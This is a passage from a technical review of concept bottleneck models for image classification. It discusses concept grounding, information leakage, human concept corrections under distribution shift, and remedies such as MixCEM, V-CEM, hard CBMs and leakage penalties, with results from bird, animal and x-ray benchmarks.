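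Concept scores can be tied more closely to the right part of an image without lowering accuracy. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, drew a 90-pixel box around the point that most influenced each concept and checked whether it contained the right part of the bird. For ordinary CBMs on eight different backbones, the box contained the right part 12% to 26% of the time. A box that size covers about 16% of a 224-pixel picture, so some of these models did no better than a randomly placed box. Huang and colleagues then built a CBM that predicts concepts from learned examples of bird parts. Its boxes contained the right part 42% to 71% of the time, and its species accuracy was slightly higher than the ordinary CBM's on all eight backbones.

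The linear concept detectors in post-hoc CBMs have a similar weakness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that such detectors often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on things that merely accompany the concept.

### What a reader of the scores learns

People read concept scores to find out why a model gave its answer. If the scores aren't grounded, a beak score may reflect the species the model has already recognized rather than the beak in the image.

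The audit contains some evidence for this reading. With species-level labels, the CEM gets about 5.7 of the 112 concepts wrong per picture. Saralajew and colleagues also compared its yes-or-no predictions with all 200 species lists, and the closest list differed from them in only 3.9 concepts on average. The closest list belonged to the wrong species in about 30% of pictures, so in those pictures it must have fitted the predictions better than the right list by about six concepts on average. Scattered mistakes about individual parts would be unlikely to do that. The CEM seems to get concepts wrong in sets that match another species, although some of these birds may really look like that species.

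In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) trained CBMs independently on CUB and joined the encoder of one to the label predictor of another. Accuracy fell by less than one point, so the scores evidently mean the same thing in each model. This doesn't show that the scores respond to the named concepts, because encoders that identified the species and output its listed concepts would also pass. The test is better at detecting scores that only a model's own label predictor can use. On a synthetic task with little weight on the concept loss, the models had near-perfect accuracy, but swapping their parts reduced it to chance.

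A species description has some use, because a reader who sees "curved beak" next to a photograph of a straight beak has good reason to doubt the predicted species. The scores are much less useful for judging how the model reached its answer. A curved beak, a black wing and a red crown look like three pieces of evidence, but the model may have relied on the head alone. If the network had recognized the species from the forest behind the bird, the concept layer would still list beaks and wings, because it only has concepts for parts of the bird.

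### Poor grounding under shift

The effect of poor grounding on shifted data should depend on what the scores use instead. Scores that rely on the background will fail when it changes. Scores that rely on the bird's head should still work against a new background, but fail when the head is hidden or no longer matches the rest of the bird, as in SUB's altered birds. Many concepts would then be wrong together, so redundant concepts would not help. Relying on the head, which doesn't change with the background, may explain how CBMs can beat a standard network on TravelingBirds even though their scores often don't depend on the parts they name.

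The colored-digit test by De Felice and colleagues is still the clearest evidence that a badly grounded encoder can cause failure under shift. The causal model in that test recovered once it received the true digit. But the test used an artificial cue, and digits don't have parts.

Research on photographs has mostly tested whether separating the bird from its background helps. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, cut each picture into regions, scored the concepts in each region, and had the model learn a weight for each region. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 68.7% for the same model applied to the whole picture. The difference is small next to a spread of more than one point between runs. Without the loss that ties the scores to the named concepts, worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, so any gain came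 from the regions and not from getting the concepts right. Two training methods designed for spurious correlations, with no concept layer, reached 86.0% and 92.9%.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Vision and Language Concepts through Optimal Transport Semantic Flow*, report much larger differences. They replaced the backgrounds of CUB pictures with randomly colored noise. An ordinary CBM fell from 78.3% to 30.1% and a CEM from 80.4% to 40.2%. Their own model, which matches concepts to image regions, fell from 89.9% to 82.0%, and an earlier model of that kind fell from 85.3% to 67.5%. These results fit the idea that grounding protects against shift, but their model also identifies likely background regions and discourages matches with them, which might be enough to explain its advantage. In this test, they didn't measure whether its scores responded to the right parts of the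 birds, and they didn't include a network without concepts.

No one has tested whether a model predicts species more accurately on shifted pictures when it scores the wing by looking at the wing instead of the head. The two versions of the 33-pixel model would be a natural starting point, since they differ in their training labels and the one trained on labels for each photograph is better grounded. However, its scores correctly identify the species of only 25% of the birds on ordinary pictures, compared with 43% for the version that relies on heads.

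## Does correcting concepts by hand rescue shifted inputs?

A model that fails on shifted images may still be useful if a person can correct its concepts. For example, a network can fail completely on a noisy x-ray in which a radiologist still sees a bone spur. A concept layer lets the radiologist enter that finding, which an ordinary network doesn't allow. Concept layers could therefore help under shift even where they don't make the model more accurate on its own.

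On unshifted knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that two corrections cut the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that several of the most accurate concept models respond poorly to corrections on shifted images, even though corrections should have more room to help there because the encoder gets more concepts wrong. They call this failure *leakage poisoning*. Information that reaches the label predictor through a bypass helps on familiar inputs but becomes misleading on shifted ones, and it stays in the model after a person corrects the concepts.

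### What a correction replaces

In a plain CBM, a correction overwrites a concept score with a constant, such as 1 for "present". Once a person has corrected all the concepts, the label predictor f receives the true concept values c and nothing else:

ŷ = f(c)

The image x no longer appears in the formula, so the model must make the same prediction for a clean photograph and a noisy one of the same bird. This also holds for CBMs that pass on logits, because the values that stand for "present" and "absent" are fixed after training.

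In a CEM, a correction only chooses between two vectors that both depend on the image. With every concept corrected, the prediction is

ŷ = f(v₁(x), …, vₖ(x))

where vᵢ(x) is the "present" or "absent" vector for concept i. A hybrid model's prediction becomes f(c, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) holds its unnamed units. Both formulas still contain x.

Suppose a CEM's "present" vector for "red wing" adds 2 points to the correct species' score on average, plus or minus 1 depending on the photograph. On clean photographs, the varying part helps distinguish between red-winged species. Now suppose noise pushes that part to −5. If a person corrects "red wing" from 0.1 to 1, the model switches to the "present" vector, which now contributes 2 − 5 = −3 points to the correct species' score, even though the bird does have a red wing.

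### Corrections on noisy pictures

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained eight concept models on bird photographs (CUB), animal photographs (AwA2, with 50 animals and 85 concepts), faces and small everyday images. They also made incomplete versions of the bird and animal tasks by keeping only 22 of the bird concepts and 9 of the animal concepts.

The main test used a form of salt-and-pepper noise, which randomly changes up to 10% of an image's color values to the maximum or minimum. People can still make out the birds, but with the full list of concepts and no corrections, the plain CBM's accuracy on them fell from 71.0% to 14.4% and the CEM's from 76.7% to 9.7%. The published table of noise results doesn't include an ordinary network, so it doesn't show whether a concept layer helps against noise without human corrections.

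The next table shows accuracy after a simulated expert has corrected *every* concept. IntCEM is a CEM trained to respond well to corrections, and ProbCBM represents each concept as a distribution over vectors. The last row is for a small network that predicts the label from the true concepts, without the image.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts, clean | Noisy | Animals, 85 concepts, clean | Noisy | Animals, 9 concepts, clean | Noisy |
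| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBM | 79.6% | 79.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 69.6% | 69.6% |
| ProbCBM | 87.8% | 87.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| Hybrid CBM | 87.5% | 24.3% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 92.4% | 28.6% |
| Post-hoc CBM with bypass | 77.2% | 18.4% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 97.0% | 76.0% |
| CEM | 92.1% | 44.6% | 98.9% | 44.8% | 96.7% | 35.5% |
| IntCEM | 96.1% | 78.0% | 99.6% | 64.7% | 96.8% | 42.1% |
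| MixCEM | 96.6% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 83.7% |
| True concepts, no image | 87.6% | 87.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 76.4% | 76.4% |

The CBM and ProbCBM score the same on clean and noisy pictures, as the formula requires. This holds for ProbCBM because correcting a concept replaces its vector with a learned average that doesn't depend on the image. The CEM scores 47 to 61 points lower on noisy pictures, even though every concept has been set to its correct value.

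A bypass doesn't always do this much damage. With all 85 animal concepts, the hybrid and post-hoc models recovered almost completely, while the CEM did not. With all 112 bird concepts, however, the CEM reached 96.1% on noisy pictures, while the post-hoc model with a bypass reached only 50.3%. The damage presumably depends on how heavily each label predictor learned to rely on its bypass, which is hard to predict from the design alone.

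Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also plotted the CEM's concept vectors in two dimensions. Vectors from clean and noisy pictures formed separate groups, even after the simulated expert had corrected every concept. The plot and the accuracy figures fit the same explanation, but the accuracy figures are better evidence because such plots can distort distances.

### How much of the rescue comes from the model?

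In a plain CBM with every concept corrected, the person has supplied everything that determines the answer. The full bird list identifies the species uniquely, so a lookup table would do just as well. It is more informative to look at partial corrections, where the model still has to contribute something. CUB's 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing color, and the simulated expert corrects randomly chosen groups. These are the results on noisy birds:

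| Model | No groups corrected | 20% | 40% | 60% | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBM | 14.4% | 38.3% | 77.6% | 91.9% | 98.0% |
| CEM | 9.7% | 32.6% | 68.3% | 85.1% | 96.1% |
| IntCEM | 11.0% | 57.1% | 90.3% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| MixCEM | 17.3% | 62.2% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
| True concepts, no image | 0.5% | 9.3% | 49.5% | 86.4% | 100.0% |

With 40% of the groups corrected, the plain CBM scores 28 points higher than the network given only the corrected concepts, so it seems to get useful information from the noisy picture. With 60% corrected, the CEM scores slightly lower than that network, so its user would do better to use only the corrected concepts.

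Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turn this comparison into a requirement called *bounded intervenability*. For any test data, and any set S of corrected concepts, it asks that

accuracy of the corrected model ≥ accuracy of the best predictor that knows only the concepts in S

The right-hand side refers to the original data distribution. The condition is sensible because seeing a picture shouldn't make a well-informed model worse, but no model can satisfy it for every shift. For example, suppose the concepts identify every species except two that share all their values. If the test data contain only those two species in equal numbers, and the pictures are too noisy to help, no model can exceed 50% accuracy. The shifts in these experiments avoid this problem because they change the pictures but not the mix of species.

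Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated the right-hand side with one network, trained on concept lists with a random quarter of the entries hidden. With 112 concepts, nearly every training example therefore showed more than 60% of the list. The network was rarely trained on lists showing only 20% or 40% of the concepts, so its scores on such lists are probably too low and the requirement too easy to meet. The CBM's 28-point lead is probably too large for the same reason.

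### How MixCEM limits the damage

MixCEM tries to keep the bypass on familiar inputs and shrink it on unfamiliar ones. It works as follows:

1. The model learns two constant vectors for each concept, aᵢ⁺ for "present" and aᵢ⁻ for "absent". These *global embeddings* are the same for every picture.
2. From the image, it computes a *residual* for each of them, rᵢ⁺(x) and rᵢ⁻(x), which can carry information that the concept labels lack.
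3. It uses the constant vectors and the residuals together to estimate the probability pᵢ that the concept is present.
4. It shrinks the residuals according to how uncertain that estimate is, so that vᵢ⁺ = aᵢ⁺ + (1 − H(pᵢ)) · rᵢ⁺(x), and likewise for vᵢ⁻.
5. It mixes vᵢ⁺ and vᵢ⁻ in proportion to pᵢ, as a CEM does, and a linear label predictor receives the mixed vectors. A person's correction replaces pᵢ at this step.

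H is the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction in bits. It is 1 when pᵢ is 0.5 and 0 when pᵢ is 0 or 1, so the model drops the residual entirely at 0.5 and keeps 53% of it at 0.9 and 92% at 0.99. This should help with noise because concept predictions were noticeably less certain on noisy bird images than on clean ones. After training, the method also rescales the probabilities on held-out data so that they reflect the model's real error rate.

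Correction can fail when the model is confidently wrong about a concept. In the red-wing example, an initial estimate of 0.6 would shrink the harmful −5 to about −0.15, and the correction would work. With an initial estimate of 0.1, the −5 would shrink only to −2.7, and the corrected concept would still count slightly against the right species.

Training adds two safeguards. *Residual dropout* randomly sets residuals to zero, so the label predictor has to cope without them. At test time, the model averages 50 predictions with different residuals removed. The loss also has an additional term:

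L_Y(f(v), y) + λ · L_C(p, c) + λ_p · L_Y(f(a), y)

The first two terms are the usual label and concept losses. The third trains the label predictor to predict the label using only the constant vectors, chosen according to the true concepts. This prepares it for cases where a person has corrected every concept and the image is useless.

This third term seems to be a large part of why corrections work. In tests on a quarter of the training data for the 22-concept bird task, lowering its weight made corrections less effective on both clean and noisy pictures. Changing the dropout rate made little difference unless the model dropped every residual. MixCEM responded well to corrections even when λ was zero, so that nothing trained its concept predictions to match the labels. A good response to corrections is therefore not evidence that the model's own concept predictions are right.

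### How large are the gains?

On noisy animals with all 85 concepts corrected, MixCEM beat the CEM by 55 points, but the true concepts alone were enough for a perfect score. The version with nine concepts is more informative. MixCEM scored 83.7% on it and the CEM scored 35.5%, though much of that 48-point gap reflects how badly the CEM did. The network that never received the image scored 76.4%, so MixCEM gained about 7 points from the noisy images. On birds with 22 concepts, the corresponding gain was 3 points.

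The simulated expert also had an unrealistic advantage on the animal task. The nine concepts include "fierce" and "solitary", which nobody can see in a photograph of one animal. A person would have to recognize the animal and then recall how it lives, but once they had recognized it, they would no longer need the model. The bird task has a milder version of this problem because its "correct" values describe the species, even when the photograph doesn't show the relevant body part.

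MixCEM was also somewhat more accurate without corrections on the 22-concept bird task, scoring 29.69% at 5% noise compared with the CEM's 24.08%. Above 10% noise, it did about as well as the other models. On the noisy animal task with all 85 concepts, it scored slightly lower than the CEM before corrections, at 17.8% compared with 20.2%, so the uncertainty gate alone doesn't reliably make the model more robust.

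MixCEM's advantage after corrections extended to other kinds of shift. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blurred, rotated and rescaled the pictures, and reduced their resolution. On pictures shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM beat the CEM and IntCEM by up to 20 points with every concept corrected. On TravelingBirds with an incomplete concept list, it beat IntCEM by more than 10 points.

They also tested a change of domain. The models learned from sets of 11 handwritten digits, with labels for five of the digits as concepts, and had to predict whether the sum of all 11 exceeded a quarter of its maximum. At test time, photos of house numbers replaced the handwritten digits. With all five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC was higher than the CEM's by about 31 points, IntCEM's by 7 and ProbCBM's by 3. AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The CEM performed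 poorly on this task in general, so the smaller leads are more informative.

MixCEM did not meet the bounded-intervenability requirement on the small everyday images and, briefly, on faces. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues blame noisy concept labels, which came from CLIP in the first case and from subjective human judgments in the second. They also acknowledge that MixCEM has more parameters and settings to tune than a CEM, and that it doesn't always regain its clean accuracy when concepts are missing. More fundamentally, a shift can make a concept unreadable even to the expert, who then can't correct it, and its residual may continue to cause wrong predictions.

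### Removing the image from a corrected concept

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in CEMs and chose a simpler remedy in *V-CEM*. Their model also computes a vector for each concept from the image, but correcting a concept replaces its vector with a constant, μᵢ⁺ for "present" or μᵢ⁻ for "absent". A corrected concept therefore carries no information from the image.

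For this to work, the label predictor must already be used to vectors near those constants. V-CEM represents each concept by a normal distribution with mean μ̂ᵢ(x) and variances σ²ᵢ(x), and training penalizes its distance from a standard distribution around the right constant:

½ · [‖μ̂ᵢ(x) − μᵢ‖² + Σ(σ²ᵢ − 1 − log σ²ᵢ)]

Here μᵢ is μᵢ⁺ or μᵢ⁻, and the sum runs over the vector's dimensions. The penalty is zero when the mean equals the constant and every variance is 1. The model behaves like a CEM when the penalty has no weight and like a plain CBM when the weight is large. De Santis and colleagues used a weight of 0.05.

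V-CEM kept most of the CEM's accuracy on clean data. When the task was to predict three facial attributes from seven others, V-CEM and the CEM both scored 64.5%, while the plain CBMs scored 50% to 51%. V-CEM was half a percentage point less accurate than the CEM on restaurant reviews and three points more accurate at adding two handwritten digits.

For the shifted data, De Santis and colleagues blended each input with random noise:

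x̃ = (1 − θ) · x + θ · ε

They then corrected a growing share of the concepts each model had got wrong. The CEM hardly improved. V-CEM improved about as much as the plain CBMs and more than ProbCBM on four of the five datasets, the exception being film reviews. They report these results as curves, so the exact sizes of the gaps are not available.

At θ = 1, the input is pure noise, so no person could correct any concepts by looking at it. The simulated corrections come from the true concept labels instead. The V-CEM paper also tests no shift other than random noise, and the model has no mechanism for flagging unfamiliar inputs to its user.

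This test also corrected only the concepts that the model got wrong. In V-CEM, the concepts it got right keep vectors computed from the noisy input, which may still mislead the label predictor. A user could avoid this by confirming correct concepts as well as fixing wrong ones. But a fully corrected V-CEM uses only the named concepts, like a plain CBM, whereas MixCEM can still use part of its residual. De Santis and colleagues didn't compare the two.

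### People are not perfect correctors

All these experiments replace the person with a program that reads the true concept labels. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested real people in two online studies with 705 participants in total.

In the first study, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request". In the second, they distinguished two species of sparrow, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items without feedback, and the model's label was right for eight and wrong for two. The CBM had six concepts, few enough for people to check, and Bogani and colleagues trained its two parts independently.

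They randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of support. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

| Support from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the person can change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. On sparrows, only the two kinds with concepts were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the label alone. Being able to change the concepts added at most a point over only seeing them.

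People were more likely to change a concept value when it was wrong. On sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones. On emails, where the concepts are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. But they left at least two thirds of the errors in place, whereas the simulated expert fixes every error it is asked about. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did.

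Without those inactive participants, accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the label alone. More motivated people may be more accurate and more likely to use the controls, which would exaggerate the benefit. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference on emails, so motivation probably isn't the whole explanation. Participants who used the controls also rated the model lower on one of eight trust questions, about whether it could outperform a novice.

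Earlier studies were much smaller. As Bogani and colleagues describe them, Das and colleagues (2023) found that concept-based explanations improved people's play in two games, but the players couldn't change any concepts. Furby and colleagues (2025) let people adjust a CBM's concepts in blackjack and found some benefit, especially when the model was less accurate, but they had only 13 people per condition. They also tested dermatology experts on images, but had no comparison group without the concepts or the controls for adjusting them, so the effect of corrections is unclear.

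Bogani and colleagues did not test shifted inputs. They took their items from the ordinary test sets and chose sparrow pictures in which all six concepts were clearly visible. Their correction rates still give a rough idea of when manual corrections might help. Ten sparrow pictures have 60 concept values. If six values are wrong, people changing values at the observed rates would fix two and make almost three correct ones wrong. If a shift makes 30 values wrong, they would fix about ten and make one or two correct ones wrong. Corrections by ordinary users could therefore help more under shift than on clean data, provided that people can judge the shifted pictures about as well as the clear ones.

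## Can leakage be removed, and should it be?

The simplest way to stop a concept score from carrying extra information is to round it to yes or no. In the red-wing example, this would erase the difference between 0.71 and 0.64 that revealed the species. Rounding usually lowers accuracy, and most other remedies are meant to avoid that loss. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage should stay.

### Hard scores

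Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, built hard CBMs whose label predictor f trains only on true yes-or-no concepts. At test time, the model samples 200 lists of yes-or-no concepts from the encoder's probabilities and averages f's predictions over them. Since f never receives probabilities as input, it can't learn to use extra information encoded in them.

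They tested this on CUB with all 112 concepts and on hospital records, where models use 22 concepts, such as "severe fever", to compute a warning score from 0 to 15. In the table, "all concepts" is the share of cases in which a model gets every concept right.

| Model | Records, all concepts | Records, label | Birds, all concepts | Birds, label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
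| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With hard scores, results were 1.4 points worse than the best joint model's on the records and 3.2 points worse on the birds. The bird comparison is uneven because the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60, and only the hard model's label predictor had a hidden layer. The independent soft model and the hard model train their encoders on the same objective, so leakage can't explain the 20-point gap between their concept results.

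In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds for 100 passes and found that hard scores lowered a jointly trained CBM's accuracy by 5.8 points on birds and 2.3 on animals.

### Predicting concepts in order

A hard CBM predicts each concept separately, so it can draw a list that contains both "fur" and "scales". The autoregressive model in the table's last row predicts each concept from the image and the concepts it has already drawn.

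Corrections then need an extra step, because a correction late in the order should also affect earlier concepts. The model draws many lists of concept values with the corrected value fixed. It weights each list by the probability it would have given the corrected value, based on the earlier concepts in that list. If a person confirms "scales", for example, lists that include "fur" get little weight.

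On birds, this model gets all 112 concepts right 81.4% of the time and the species right 81.7%. We would expect such close numbers if the model recognized the species and then listed that species' usual concepts. Predicting concepts from one another makes that easier, so the method may remove hidden codes while making grounding worse. A Blue Jay with a yellow crown would be a good test, but the main experiments by Havasi and colleagues include no shifted data.

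For incomplete concept lists, they add a *side channel* of unnamed yes-or-no units, 100 of them on birds. This is a bypass, but it can be turned off. A small network learns to guess the unnamed units from the named concepts, and the model can use those guesses instead of the real values. The same network helps to estimate a completeness score,

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

which is 1 when the image adds nothing to the concepts. With few concepts, the side channel brought the hard model up to the accuracy of a leaky joint CBM, and corrections still worked. Training the full system took about 6 times as long as training a soft CBM on birds and 19 times as long on the hospital records.

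### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, treat leakage as a kind of distribution shift. If an encoder is trained only on 4s and 5s, its scores for other digits have no defined meaning, but a label predictor can still exploit any information they contain. A GlanceNet therefore does not classify such inputs. It learns to reconstruct each image from its concepts and some unnamed factors, and learns a typical representation for each class. It rejects an image that it reconstructs badly or whose representation is far from that of every class. The thresholds are set to accept 95% of the training images.

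In one test, the encoder was trained on images of 4s and 5s, and a classifier then tried to tell odd from even among the other digits. Leakage was twice the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%, so 0% meant it did no better than chance. Leakage was about 28% for an ordinary CBM and about 2% for the GlanceNet, after the GlanceNet rejected roughly 85% of the images and gave them random labels.

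Without the rejection step, the GlanceNet's leakage went back up to about 30%, so its concept scores contained as much extra information as the CBM's. Giving random labels to 85% of the images would by itself reduce leakage from 30% to about 4.5%.

GlanceNets are the only remedy here whose main experiments include inputs unlike the training data, and they handle those inputs by making no prediction. That may be right for a digit missing from the training data, but it would be little use to a hospital with a new scanner. It also doesn't address codes like the red-wing one, which work on familiar pictures. On ordinary data, GlanceNets were about as accurate as CBMs in 14 of 15 comparisons. According to *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023), they need a fair number of concept labels.

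### Penalizing extra information

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a second network to predict each concept's representation zⱼ from the true concept value alone, and they reward the encoder for making this easy. This reduces

I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ)

which is the information that zⱼ carries about the image once the true concept is known. In the red-wing example, the second network knows only that both birds have red wings, so it can't predict 0.71 for one and 0.64 for the other. The encoder does better by giving both the same score.

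The leakage penalty applies to real uncertainty as well as to information hidden in the concept scores, though. If a blurred red wing scores 0.6 and a sharp one 0.99, the difference counts as extra information. A strong penalty could therefore remove the uncertainty that methods such as MixCEM use to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Galliamov and colleagues penalize all the information that the concept scores carry about the image, while rewarding scores that match the concepts and predict the label. On birds, every model they tried became more accurate. A jointly trained soft CBM, for example, rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. On animals, the changes in accuracy ranged from −1.3 to +0.3 points.

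The penalty also reduced leakage. With the full list of bird concepts, the soft CBM's oracle impurity score fell from 4.7 to 2.0. With only the less useful half of the concepts, it fell from 16.3 to 13.2, a smaller proportional drop even though leakage was worse.

It isn't clear why the penalty works. It reduced the information about the image in IntCEM, as intended, but penalized CBMs retained more of that information than plain CBMs did. Varying the penalty's strength gave inconclusive results. The method also changes the models slightly to make the penalty computable, which might account for part of the gain. The main robustness test replaces some concepts with noise and leaves the images unchanged, so it doesn't show how the penalized models handle shifted inputs.

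### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. If the concept list is incomplete, a label predictor that uses only the concepts can't be accurate, and he doubts people will accept a large loss of accuracy for interpretability. He proposes controlling leakage instead.

Suppose each concept's representation has two parts: c̄ᵢ, which a correction overwrites, and a residual rᵢ, which it leaves alone. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions:

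- **Sufficiency:** I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)
- **Localization:** I(y; c̄ᵢ | rᵢ, ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(y; cᵢ | c₋ᵢ)

Here r stands for all the residuals, and the subscript −i means "all concepts except i". Sufficiency means the residuals contain everything in the image, beyond the concepts, that helps predict the label. If two species share every listed concept and differ only in tail length, the residuals have to record tail length. Localization means a concept's information about the label is in the part that a correction changes. If the residuals also recorded wing color, correcting "red wing" might have little effect.

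To encourage benign leakage, he adds a loss that measures label error after correcting every concept. For a hybrid model with unnamed units ψ(x), it is

L_int = L_Y(f(c, ψ(x)), y)

Suppose corrections are already localized and f is flexible enough. The lowest value that f can reach is then

H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c)

Training can't change H(y | c), so lowering the loss means putting more information about the label into the residuals, which is sufficiency.

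The proof only assumes localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that networks tend to localize concepts anyway, because using a corrected value where it appears is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere. In support, he trained an ordinary network with L_int, treating 22 of its neurons as concepts but using no concept loss. The neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%, and correcting them improved the network's answers.

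His main example uses the bird task with 22 concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed units, trained with L_int, identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. Their concept AUCs were nearly equal, at 93.7% and 93.9%. The hybrid also improved when a simulated expert corrected its concepts, but a hybrid trained without L_int did not.

### How much do missing concepts cost?

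The 26-point gap is too large for missing concepts alone to explain. In the MixCEM experiments, a network given only the true values of these 22 concepts identified 87.6% of the birds. A strict bottleneck with a perfect encoder would therefore beat both of Espinosa Zarlenga's models. The independent CBM does badly largely because its encoder makes mistakes, and 22 concepts have little redundancy to compensate for them. The unnamed units can help make up for both the mistakes and the missing concepts.

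The animal task with nine concepts is a cleaner case. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear classifier using the nine true concepts reached 76.2%. A hard CBM scored 68.2%, and the paper's model, which has 20 unnamed units, scored 91.8%. A better concept encoder could not close the gap between 76.2% and 91.8%, because the linear classifier already used the true concepts.

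Leakage adds much less accuracy when the concept list is complete. On birds with all 112 concepts, the hard CBM scored 69.6%, a CEM 70.5% and the new model 71.8%. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument about accuracy is therefore well supported for short concept lists but matters little for long, redundant ones.

### When a true correction does harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, later showed that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the authors. They define the *intervention harm* of correcting a set S of concepts as

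η(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss with no corrections

A positive value means true information made the model worse. They prove that a model can satisfy localization exactly and come as close to sufficiency as one likes, yet the harm can still be arbitrarily large.

To illustrate the construction with an invented knee example, suppose severity is 1 point for a bone spur plus 10 points for a narrowed joint, and only the spur is a named concept. The residual stores whether the narrowing matches the *predicted* spur value (both present or both absent), not the narrowing itself. The label predictor can then work out the narrowing by comparing the residual with the predicted spur value.

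Now take a knee with a spur and no narrowing, where the encoder has missed the spur:

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spur, as f receives it | absent (wrong) | present (right) |
| Residual | "same" | "same" |
| Narrowing, as f infers it | absent (right) | present (wrong) |
| Predicted severity | 0 | 11 |
| True severity | 1 | 1 |

Correcting a misread spur replaces a 1-point error with a 10-point error, because the residual still refers to the old spur value. If the encoder misreads 1% of spurs, correcting every misreading raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Yet the leakage looks benign, because the true spur value and the residual together reveal the narrowing 99% of the time, and the information about the spur is in the part that the correction changes.

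The theorem is a little narrower than it sounds. The harm can grow without limit only because the severity scale can. L_int would also penalize this model heavily, since correcting its only concept means correcting all of them. An encoder that stored the narrowing directly would reduce L_int to zero. The example therefore shows that the two conditions are not a guarantee, but it does not refute the loss. Espinosa Zarlenga had already written that benign leakage alone can't ensure a good response to corrections, because that also depends on the label predictor.

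### Correcting only some of the concepts

L_int trains a model for the case where someone has corrected every concept. Real users correct a few, and in the study by Bogani and colleagues they left most errors in place. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a *monotonic* objective:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before)

During training, the method corrects a random set of concepts, then one more chosen at random, and penalizes the model if the extra correction increases its loss. The method doesn't let this penalty change the concept predictions, because the model might then lower the penalty by making those predictions worse.

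The first experiments tested hybrid models on synthetic data with five known concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. With neither the L_int nor the L_mono objective, 84% of the possible orders for correcting the concepts made the model worse at some point than it was with no corrections. L_int removed the average harm at the end of the sequence but not at the steps before it. Adding L_mono cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. Harm was generally more common when the label depended more on hidden concepts.

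The CUB experiment used 80 lists of 50 concepts, with 512 random correction orders for each list. With L_int alone, correcting all 50 concepts lowered the loss by 0.0019 on average, but 91.2% of the orders included at least one harmful correction. Adding L_mono reduced that share to 51.4% and the average worst harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%.

These effects on birds are tiny. An increase of 0.0054 in this loss lowers the typical probability assigned to the right species by about half a percent, say from 0.800 to 0.796. Any increase above 0.00000001 counted as harmful. The benefit of correcting all 50 concepts was smaller still, so these models hardly responded to corrections. One reason may be that the "true" values were crowdworkers' noisy labels for individual photographs. The averages could hide larger harm on particular photographs.

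L_int had a drawback here too, because it raised the mean squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156. Adding L_mono lowered the error only to 0.146.

Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections do harm because they give the label predictor combinations of concepts and residuals that were absent from training. In effect, the correction creates a distribution shift inside the model. L_mono prepares the label predictor for such combinations.

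Marcou and colleagues try to avoid the mismatch by updating the residuals as well. Their model predicts how the concepts and residuals vary together for each image, using a joint normal distribution. When a person changes the concept scores from μ_c to c*, the expected residuals change from μ_r to

μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (c* − μ_c)

where Σ_cc contains the covariances among the concepts and Σ_rc those between residuals and concepts. In the knee example, such a model could in principle change "same" to "different" when someone corrects the spur. On the 22-concept bird task, it scored 68.2% without corrections and above 90% with all of them. It still needed L_int. With 500 residual units and no L_int, corrections had almost no effect.

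### Can people still follow the model?

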